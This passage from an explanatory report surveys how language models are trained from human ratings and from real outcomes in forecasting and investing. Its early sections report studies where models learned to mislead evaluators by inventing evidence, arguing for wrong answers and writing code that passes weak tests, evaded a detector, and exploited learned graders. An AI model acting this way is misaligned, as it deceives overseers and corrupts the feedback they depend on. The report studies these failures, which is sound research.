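| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' work was hardly more correct than before. The reading models became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes contradicted itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators couldn't easily follow, so they relied on their own tests, and even wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one case, evaluators caught the mistake in a program that passed 58% of the full test set but accepted one that passed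 only 27%.

Haste may explain part of this, since three minutes is little time for a passage of several thousand words. But the people who rated arguments for the second reward model had no time limit, and training on their ratings still produced misleading arguments. The programming result is evidence about incomplete tests as much as about human judgement. Both models were small, each with about seven billion parameters.

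When Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. For the reading task, however, several people working without a time limit had supplied the correct answers. On that task, training on careful human judgement produced a better model than training on a prediction of what people would approve.

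This behaviour may be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses this activity and had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own model.

### Helping people judge

One response is to give the judge an AI assistant. Leike described two such experiments from his time at OpenAI. In one, people planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and researchers trained a critic model to point them out. The critic missed far fewer planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did. But when people used the critic to help decide whether a program was correct, the rise in their average accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

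In the other experiment, researchers trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. They trained an "honest" model to solve school mathematics problems correctly and a "sneaky" one to get them wrong, and trained both to convince a small model that their solutions were right. The small model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at judging the honest model's solutions. When the researchers rewarded the honest model only for correct answers, people became worse at judging its solutions. However, the model trained to write easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than it could have.

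In debate, a related idea, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Results on reading questions are mixed in the experiments that Wen and colleagues cite. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, but Parrish and colleagues had found in 2022 that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard questions. Wen and colleagues also point out that researchers had rarely tested any of these aids on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

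A different approach accepts that the supervisor is weaker and hopes the system will learn what the supervisor meant, mistakes aside. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation, and Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in 2023 with a small model in the role of the human:

1. They trained the small model on half of the data, using correct labels.
2. The small model labelled the other half, making some mistakes.
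3. They trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels.
4. They compared it with the small model and with a large model trained on correct labels.

The large model did better than the small model that supervised it on a range of language tasks, though not as well as it would have with correct labels. It improved very little on its supervisor at predicting which response people prefer, which is a reward model's task. Leike took this as some evidence that training on human ratings will stop working well once models are more capable than the raters. He added that people make different mistakes from small models, so the experiment is only an analogy.

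### Making scarce expert feedback go further

Even when experts can judge the work, their time is scarce. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) looked for ways to use fewer expert reviews. They chose two fuzzy tasks, writing a 1,000-word short story and planning the best first experiment for a proposed AI safety project. A stronger language model took the expert's role, writing a detailed critique of each story or plan and scoring it from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed stories by the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed plans by Claude Haiku 4.5.

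Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They treated that gain as 100% and measured how much of it cheaper methods could recover. In those methods, a copy of the smaller model did the everyday grading:

1. The expert reviews a first batch of work, and the grader learns from the reviews.
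2. The writer trains against the grader's scores.
3. After a few hundred steps the expert reviews a fresh batch, since the writer's work has changed.
4. The grader learns from the new reviews and training continues.

The fresh reviews are necessary because the writer learns to exploit the grader. Without them, the expert's score rose at first and then fell, while the grader's score kept rising. Wen and colleagues found a similar result with human evaluators, except that their evaluators were fooled too.

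| How the grader learned | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, only the expert's instructions | 8% of the gain | 39% |
| Rubrics based on the expert's critiques | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the expert's critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer reviews, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

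Rubrics were cheap, but they hardly helped after the first round, and for the experiment plans they did no better than an untrained grader. Training the grader on full critiques worked much better. A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the most thorough version, broke down within 200 steps of the start of every new round. Graders that saw the critiques without the scores did as well as those that saw both, so a developer with a limited budget should ask experts for their reasons.

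A tenfold reduction from 100,000 reviews still leaves about 10,000, which would take a human expert 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's opinions may be easier for another language model to learn than a person's would be. Opus, which served as the expert, also set the final score. Recovering 100% of the gain therefore means that the writer scored as well with Opus as it would have after full supervision. If Opus has poor taste in stories, the writer has learned that poor taste.

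### Work that no expert can judge

All of these experiments relied on a source more reliable than the judgement being tested. Wen and colleagues had answer keys, Burns and colleagues had correct labels, and Ye and Benton had a stronger model. Ye and Benton also say that they studied only work an expert can still assess. None of the experiments shows that assisted experts can train a system on a task where it is already better than every expert.

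Leike has proposed a way to test judges without an answer key. Researchers take a piece of work whose quality they don't know and add a flaw to it. The altered version is almost certainly worse, so a good judge should prefer the original. Researchers could train a second model to make the flaws as subtle and serious as possible. Leike warns that it is difficult to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

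The test also can't reveal a mistake that nobody recognises as one. If analysts all overrate share buybacks, they wouldn't think to plant that belief in a memo as a flaw, so they could pass every such test and still teach the system to overrate buybacks.

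## What happens when forecasting models are trained on events that have since been decided?

In theory, real-world outcomes can correct a mistaken belief that every analyst shares, and forecasting is the best place to test whether a language model learns from outcomes. A forecaster gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and after that date anyone can check whether it did. A forecast also rarely affects the event, so we can use one election result to score every forecast of that election.

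Developers can train a forecasting model without a long wait for results, because thousands of questions that were open a year ago now have answers. This works only if the model's earlier training data doesn't include those answers.

### Replaying the past

The method puts the model back in a time before the answer was known:

1. The developers choose a past date and a question that was still open then, such as whether a court would rule for the plaintiff by the end of March.
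2. They give the model only news published up to that date.
3. The model reasons about the question and ends with a probability. It does this several times.
4. A separate program looks up what happened and scores each probability.
5. The training program makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely, usually with a version of GRPO.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) automated nearly all of this. Their software generated yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and companies from news articles published up to a cutoff date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then used later articles to determine how each question had turned out. Gemini sometimes made mistakes, but it had no access to the forecasts, so the model in training couldn't earn a reward by persuading it, as models could with the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues'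 study.

### Why the score rewards honest probabilities

If the evidence supports a 70% chance that an event will happen, the scoring rule has to give a forecast of 70% the best expected score. The Brier score does this. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
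|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the best expected score. In general, if the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p. The second comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. A rule that gives the best expected score for forecasting the true probability is called a proper scoring rule, and some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If developers scored the plain difference instead of its square, then for an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% would have an expected score of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% would have a better score of 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

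Another proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Turtel and colleagues used it in *Future-as-Label* and limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

Proper scoring rules reward forecasters for being well calibrated and for distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

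Brier scores are easy to misread. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. For questions with several options, researchers often add up the squared errors for all the options. Under that method, a 50% answer to a yes-or-no question scores 0.50, and an even guess among five options scores 0.80. A score of 0.6 on multi-option questions can therefore reflect more skill than 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. Scores on different sets of yes-or-no questions aren't comparable either, because one set may be harder.

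### How leaked answers ruin the experiment

The method depends on the model not already knowing the result. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Feature leakage occurs when the material given to the model contains later information, for instance because a search service has the wrong date for an article. Parametric leakage occurs when the model's pretraining data included the result.

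Either kind of leakage undermines training, because a model that remembers the answer can score well without searching for evidence and weighing it. Leakage also makes a model look better in tests than it is. If a model that normally has a Brier score of 0.20 already knows the answer to one question in ten, its average falls to 0.18, a larger improvement than training produced in some experiments. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that critics found both kinds of leakage, as well as samples that were too small, in earlier work claiming that language models were close to the best human forecasters.

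Answers can also leak in a subtle way, through the choice of questions. If researchers in June collect questions about whether various ministers will resign before the end of the year, the only ones already answered are those where the minister has gone, because a "no" can't be confirmed until the year ends. A model tested on those answered questions would do well by always predicting a resignation. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also made sure that every test forecast came after the last result in the training data, and used another language model to find and remove questions whose news articles gave away the answer.

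Parametric leakage limits how much history developers can use. An older model has more usable events after its pretraining data ends, but it is also weaker. Lee and colleagues add that a model trained on a short window of recent events can learn patterns that don't last. For example, it may expect good economic figures because all its training questions came from a boom.

Models can be trained on older events by asking them about comparisons that nobody wrote down. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting which of two research ideas would perform better on a benchmark. Existing models did no better than chance, even though they had information about the individual papers. After training on 7,000 pairs of ideas, a model picked the better idea in 77% of 1,500 newer pairs. It is still unknown whether training on such comparisons improves forecasting in general.

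### Training on prediction-market questions

The 2025 experiment used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. A 14-billion-parameter model received a question and some earlier news headlines and produced a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. The researchers trained it on each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the answers. In a second run, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

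The result was tested on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

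Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model's lead over o1 was small but statistically significant. Another model, trained with a modified form of GRPO, scored 0.192, but its lead over o1 could have been due to chance.

For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on only 5,120 generated questions. They tested it on 500 more generated questions and on 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. All the test forecasts were dated after the training period.

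| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus questions | Brier score, generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

This is a large improvement from a modest amount of data, and combining several forecasts from the untrained model doesn't reproduce it. But the untrained model was a weak starting point, since its score of 0.247 is hardly better than answering 50% every time.

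Much of the gain may also come from learning how confident to be. On the Metaculus questions, the calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. If the error was spread evenly over all the forecasts, this reduction would account for about half of the improvement in the Brier score. Better calibration is useful, but a model can become less overconfident without learning anything about the world that experts don't know.

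All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training. They did not compare the model with human forecasters or market prices, but they have published the training data and the trained model, so others can check the result.

### Learning to search, and to update

In both experiments, the model was given its news, whereas a real forecaster has to find the evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to search a dated news archive, read articles, run calculations and then give its probabilities. They had the model forecast each event on several dates before it was decided, which turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks. They scored every forecast against the eventual result.

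The extra dates show the model how the same question looks with more or less evidence, but they don't add independent results, because a surprise on election night counts against every earlier forecast of that election. To avoid leakage, Ye and colleagues used only forecast dates after the public release of the model they started from, GLM-4.5-Air.

The test used 230 events from March to May 2026 in the Forecast-Dojo collection. Many of the questions have several options, so the Brier scores below are sums over the options.

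| Forecaster | Brier score | Most likely option was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no extra training | 0.624 | 50.0% |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with single-date training, it improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because each forecast was rewarded separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast.

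They also tested whether training had made the model better at finding evidence or at using it. They saved the articles that the original and trained versions had found, then gave both sets to several models. Every model forecast slightly better with the trained version's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. The difference was larger when the original and trained versions used the same articles, with the trained one ahead by about 0.06. It was also ahead by 0.035 when neither had any articles, so more than half of its advantage didn't depend on reading them. This again suggests that better default probabilities explain much of the gain.

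Training on past events always carries some risk of leakage. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed it by asking about events that hadn't happened yet. Every evening, the system collected questions from 72 websites and chose 500, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas would fall in a certain range. The model searched the web and made its forecasts. The next evening, the system looked up the answers, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the model.

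After eight days, three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, had generally become more accurate and better calibrated. In some cases they scored higher than GPT-5.4 with web search on a separate daily test. But eight days is a short trial, and the system discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not find an answer in time. The models could also look up betting odds online, so some of the improvement may come from learning to use those odds. Waiting only one day for answers makes daily training possible, but the results provide little evidence about questions that take a year to resolve.

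### What goes wrong

A single result can reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model makes four forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%. If the event happens, the 95% forecast gets the highest reward, and training reinforces whatever reasoning led to it. The 70% forecast earns the highest average reward only over many similar events.

Lee and colleagues point out that forecasting differs from mathematics, where it is very hard to reach the right answer without sound reasoning. A forecaster can be right half the time by flipping a coin and then writing a confident explanation. If training repeats the same events, the model can learn to predict 0% or 100% for each and justify that answer, instead of learning to weigh evidence.

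The problem is worst for rare events. A US presidential election happens only once every four years, and each one is different. Lee and colleagues suggest training on the market's probability at the time for questions with few similar cases, and on the result for questions with many. This is the same trade-off as with the analysts and the share buybacks. But it would be hard for a model trained only on market prices to outperform the market.

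The standard version of GRPO has a more specific fault. Its division by the standard deviation makes large and small differences between rewards count equally. Take two forecasts of the same 70% event, one of 60% and one of 80%:

- If the event happens, the 80% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.12.
- If it doesn't happen, the 60% forecast is better by 0.28.

Over many such events, these differences cancel out exactly, since 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28, so training doesn't move the model away from 70%. But after the division, both differences are the same size. Because the 80% forecast scores better 70% of the time, training then pushes the model upwards. The same thing happens between 80% and 90%, and the push continues to 100%.

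Turtel and colleagues saw this in their 2025 experiment. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model's output described this as improbable and then gave it a probability of zero. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

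Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for foreign-language text, nonsense and missing explanations, which made these failures less common but didn't eliminate them.

Ye and colleagues have since proved that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two options, by making them too confident or too cautious, or by moving probability from one option to another. In their experiments it made forecasts too confident. The Brier and log scores worsened steadily during training, but the model picked the correct option about as often as before, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

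Lee and colleagues propose rewarding good reasoning as well as good results. A language model trained on experts' comparisons of arguments could judge the reasoning, but this would reintroduce the experts' shared mistakes. Developers could also ask the forecasting model related questions, such as who will lead the polls in October, to see whether its election forecast is based on a consistent view of the campaign. These questions would also provide more results to learn from.

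### Do any of these models beat the best people?

None of these experiments shows that training on outcomes takes a model beyond human expertise. In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, the market clearly beat the trained model, with a Brier score of 0.151 against 0.190 (lower is better). The model in *ALPHABET* also lost to the market. Its log score implies that it typically gave the actual result about two-thirds of the probability that the market did. *Future-as-Label* and *FutureWorld* compared their models only with other models.

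A market price is a demanding standard because it combines the views of many people with money at stake. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, set another. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

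The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its dataset questions come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and its market questions come from forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 in an earlier report by the institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute expected the best model to match the superforecasters in late 2026.

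Superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, that lead had gone. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above their median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

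"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data can't show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The institute says that the results fit parity better than superiority. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems' predictions on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

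Beating the market is harder still. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for each market question, so a system can do fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, checked the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Among those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

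On 5 September 2026, an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether a US state or an EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours and spent about $2,000 on computing and data. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

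The win shows that an AI system can outperform a large field of keen human forecasters over four months, but the world's best forecasters may not have entered, so it doesn't show that the system is better than they are. Metaculus (2026) calls the Cup its most popular tournament for human forecasters and doesn't pay prizes to bots. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

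Luck also affects the rankings. In a separate tournament in spring 2026, Metaculus tested 173 bots on 297 questions and concluded that professional forecasters still beat them. The ten best bots scored between 13.2 and 18.9, but the uncertainty intervals around their scores averaged about 8.5 points wide, so their order is weak evidence of which bots are better.

### Were the leading systems trained on results?

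For the most part, there is no sign that these systems were trained on past events. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Cassi's system as a series of steps in which language models break a question into smaller ones, search for current information, remove what is irrelevant or out of date and make several forecasts. Another model then turns these forecasts into a final answer. Neither this description nor the Hindustan Times article on Liang's system mentions such training.

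Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that an AI superforecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides its research. The same blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models only about six months behind these specialised systems, so much of the progress seems to come from better general models.

Some companies train their own forecasting models. Mantic, a British startup, trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 past questions, using the Brier score as the reward. Han and colleagues report that the model improved notably on a Metaculus benchmark. Torchcast, whose systems led ForecastBench's preliminary table of dataset questions in July, combines its own models with commercial ones. The institute doesn't say what Torchcast trained its own models on.

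Developers can also use results to improve a system's instructions without changing the model inside it. Hindustan Times describes how startups give their systems a snapshot of past information, ask about an event that is now over and see how different instructions or sources would have changed the forecast. They can repeat this as often as they like because the system retains nothing from earlier attempts. This method may explain some of the leading systems' success, but it is different from rewarding a model for its forecasts. There is good evidence that such rewards improve a model's forecasting, but not yet that they have made a model better than the best human forecasters.

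Even a model that forecasts as well as a superforecaster may not give equally good advice. A government considering a vaccine mandate wants to know how many people would die with the mandate and how many without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions are also harder to train on, because some of the outcomes never become known. If the government decides against the mandate, nobody will learn how many people would have died with it, so there is no result to score that forecast against.

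## Can investment returns train a better investor than analysts can?

Investing has no such gap in its record, because exchanges publish the price of every share. Nobody has to be paid to label returns, and a persuasive argument can't change them. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026), which uses share prices to test a method of learning from experience, describes market returns as abundant and objective, but also noisy, delayed and non-stationary (the patterns in them change). The noise is a serious problem for training because a single return is almost no evidence of whether a pick was good.

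### How long skill takes to show

Suppose a fund beats the market by 2 percentage points in an average year, and this excess return has a volatility of 4 points, so it often lands 4 points above or below its average. The fund's information ratio (IR), its yearly excess return divided by the volatility of that excess, is 0.5. To judge whether the record is more than luck, statisticians calculate a t-statistic, the average excess return divided by the uncertainty in that average. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of time, so

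t ≈ IR × √years

A common standard is a t of at least 2, which a fund with no skill reaches about 2% of the time.

| Information ratio | Years until t reaches 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

Even these waits are often too short. After 16 years, a fund with a true IR of 0.5 has only an even chance of showing a t-statistic above 2, and it would need about 32 years for an 80% chance.

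Making more independent picks each year can shorten the wait for a t-statistic of 2. If each pick beats the market by 1% on average, with a volatility of 20%, the information ratio (IR) for one pick is 0.05. The yearly IR is 0.05 times the square root of the number of independent picks made that year, so 100 picks give an IR of 0.5 and 400 give an IR of 1. The t-statistic reaches 2 after 1,600 picks, which take 16 years at 100 a year and four years at 400 a year.

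As with the buybacks, however, a slight correlation between results undoes this. If every pair of picks in the same year has a correlation of just 0.01, 400 picks give only as much information as about 80 independent ones, and the wait goes back up from four years to 20. Developers can also get more results by shortening the forecast from a year to a week, but this trains a short-term trader instead of a long-term investor.

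### How selection rewards luck

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever did best in a comparison. If two picks have independent returns with 20% volatility each, and one has an expected return 1 percentage point higher, the better pick will come out ahead only 51.4% of the time. Almost half of such comparisons will therefore reinforce the worse pick.

Choosing the best of many strategies makes luck look like skill. Among 100 independent strategies with no skill, there is a 90% chance that at least one will have a t above 2, and the best will typically reach about 2.5. After one year, that strategy appears to have an IR of 2.5, five times that of the skilled fund above. Developers who try many prompts, models and reward formulas and report the best result make the same kind of selection, even if they don't intend to. They can correct for it by testing the winner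 on new data or requiring a higher t, about 3.5 for 100 attempts.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much luck affects AI traders. Two runs of the same language model that differed only in the random seed, which controls the model's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Wang also looked for alpha, the part of a return that doesn't come from exposure to the whole market or to well-known investment styles, and found no statistically significant alpha in 91 runs of six models. The models bought the companies with the most positive news, but they earned as much when Wang removed the headlines, and their decisions did no better than random picks from the same sector.

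### A risk that returns reveal too late

Some strategies look excellent until they fail. Imagine one that earns 1% in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. An investor can get returns like these by selling insurance against a market crash, which brings in small, steady fees and occasionally requires an enormous payout. The average monthly return is

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22%

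With a 2% chance of a crash each month, the chance of getting through two years without one is 0.98²⁴, or 62%. So if 100 funds follow such strategies, about 62 of them will have gained 27% with no losing month. Dividing returns by volatility, a common way to adjust for risk, is even more misleading, because a record of exactly 1% every month has no volatility and the ratio becomes infinite.

An analyst who reads the fund's positions and knows how the contracts work can work out what the fund would owe in a crash before one happens. This is an advantage of foresight judgement, because the fund's own record contains no evidence of the danger. Analysts can still miss the danger if the contracts are very complicated, or if they all believe that a crash is impossible.

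With enough data, outcomes would also show that the strategy loses money. Showing this with a t-statistic of 2 takes about 6,000 monthly results, which 250 funds would produce in two years. But this assumes that the funds crash independently. If one market panic would sink them all, there is a 62% chance that all 250 will have perfect records after two years.

### Changing markets and the effect of one's own trades

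A longer record helps less when the market changes. *Alpha-R1* (2025) describes a model that learns which investment signals to use, with market performance replacing human preferences as the reward. The reward comes from a backtest, a simulation on past prices, using a formula fitted to four years of data. The formula stays fixed so that the reward doesn't shift during training, which makes learning more stable. But if the market changes, the formula may keep rewarding signals that no longer work.

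An investor's own trades also affect prices. Suppose a system correctly predicts that shares in a small company will rise by 2%. Someone investing $10,000 can buy at today's price, but a large fund may push the price up by 2% while it is still buying, and so earn nothing. A reward based on historical prices would give the system full credit in both cases. According to *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of automated strategies in prediction markets, fees and limits on capital and liquidity can change which trades a strategy makes later, so developers can't correct the reward just by subtracting costs at the end.

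### How Trading-R1 turns returns into a reward

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write an investment memo and finish with one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy. Fixed rules rewarded the memo's form and evidence, for example whether it had five to seven sections and quoted its sources. The reward for the recommendation came from share prices:

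1. A program smooths the share's price and calculates the change over 3, 7 and 15 days.
2. It divides each change by the recent volatility of such changes, so a 5% rise counts for more in a calm share than in a volatile one.
3. It combines the three figures, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.
4. It ranks the share's days by the combined figure. The top 15% become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and 3% "strong sell".
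5. The model earns 1 point for matching the label and 0.75 for the right direction with the wrong strength. It loses between 0.75 and 2.25 points for any other answer.

Xiao and colleagues wanted to penalise false buy signals about 12% more than false sell signals, because markets fall faster than they rise. However, their published table of rewards does the reverse if its rows and columns are labelled correctly. It deducts 2.25 points for a "strong sell" when the right answer was "strong buy", but only 2 points for the opposite mistake. The first step has a similar problem, because the text describes returns after the recommendation but the published algorithm calculates returns up to the day it was made. If the software did the same, the model was learning to recognise a recent trend that was already in its input, instead of predicting the next one.

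Ranking the returns keeps one extreme result from dominating the training, which is sensible with such noisy data. But each share's returns are ranked only against its own past returns, so 47% of its days count as "buy" or "strong buy" even if it did worse than every other share. The reward therefore teaches the model when to buy a share but very little about which share to buy.

Ranking also discards the size of a loss. Suppose a similar reward gave 1 point for buying the crash-insurance strategy before a month with a gain, and subtracted 2.25 points for buying it before a crash. A model that always bought would average 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 2.25 = 0.935 points, close to the maximum. Enough training on actual returns would teach the model to avoid the strategy, but this reward would teach it to keep buying, however much data the developers collected.

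The training set has about 100,000 examples but only about 5,000 results, because it includes some 20 versions of each day's information for each of 14 shares and funds over 354 trading days. Many of these results overlap, since the 15-day return from Monday is nearly the same as the one from Tuesday. The whole period contains only about 24 separate 15-day stretches.

Xiao and colleagues tested the model on five shares and an S&P 500 fund from June to August 2024. Compared with ten general language models, it had the highest return on three of the six and the second highest on the others. Its best result was a gain of 8.08% on Nvidia. The Sharpe ratio for that result, which is the return above a safe interest rate divided by volatility, is 2.72 in the results table but 1.88 in the text. The formula for t also works for the Sharpe ratio, and over a quarter of a year even 2.72 gives a t of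 only 1.4.

The test months also fall in the middle of the training period, which ran from January 2024 to May 2025. The researchers left these months out of the training data, but the model still learned from what happened afterwards. They didn't compare the model with human analysts or with holding the shares, so the test can't show that it would beat either. The researchers recommend using the model to support research and advise against relying on it for high-stakes decisions.

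### A stricter test of training on returns

Guo, Huang and colleagues separated training from testing more carefully in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026). The last result used in training dates from December 2023, and the first test forecast dates from May 2025. Their models, called AURA, look up the prices, indicators and news available on a given day and forecast a share's return over the next 1 to 126 trading days. The researchers took examples from a teacher model that had access to the results, removed those that gave away future information, and trained the AURA models to imitate the rest. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on actual returns.

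A forecast scores zero if it gets the direction wrong and up to 100 if it gets the direction right, depending on how close the predicted size is to the actual size. The momentum rule in the table is a simple baseline that uses recent price trends.

| Forecaster | Selected tasks, May 2025 to June 2026 | Selected tasks, March to June 2026 | All tasks, March to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA, 30 billion parameters | 54.7 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
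| AURA, 8 billion parameters | 47.0 | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52.4 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.0 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.5 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Momentum rule | 42.0 | 42.5 | 28.3 |

Training improved the larger AURA model a great deal from its initial score of 27.4 on the selected tasks. Its lead is clearest in the final period. The three general models came out between June and August 2026, so their training data may have included some of the earlier results. That would explain why their scores fell so far in the most recent months.

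But the selected tasks are unusually easy, because the researchers kept a task only if the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. Only 130 of the last 412 tasks met this condition. On all 412, the larger model still came first, but the smaller one did worse than the momentum rule.

The score also rewards large forecasts that involve no skill at picking shares. Imagine a share that is equally likely to rise or fall by 5%. A forecast of zero, its true average return, always scores zero. A forecast of +5% scores 50 on average, even if the forecaster has no idea which way the share will move. When returns are this noisy, a good estimate of the average should be much smaller than the typical move, yet Guo and colleagues treat small forecasts as a weakness of existing models.

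Better predictions of the size of share price moves account for 79% of the larger model's improvement. On the selected tasks, the model scored about 70 out of 100 for size whenever it got the direction right. If it did equally well on the full set, its score of 35.2 means it got the direction right about half the time, no better than chance. It may have been worse at size and better at direction, but we can't tell from the combined score. Knowing how much a share is likely to move helps an investor manage risk, but not decide whether to buy. Guo and colleagues also did not measure profits after trading costs or compare the models with human analysts.

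### What a few months of trading can show

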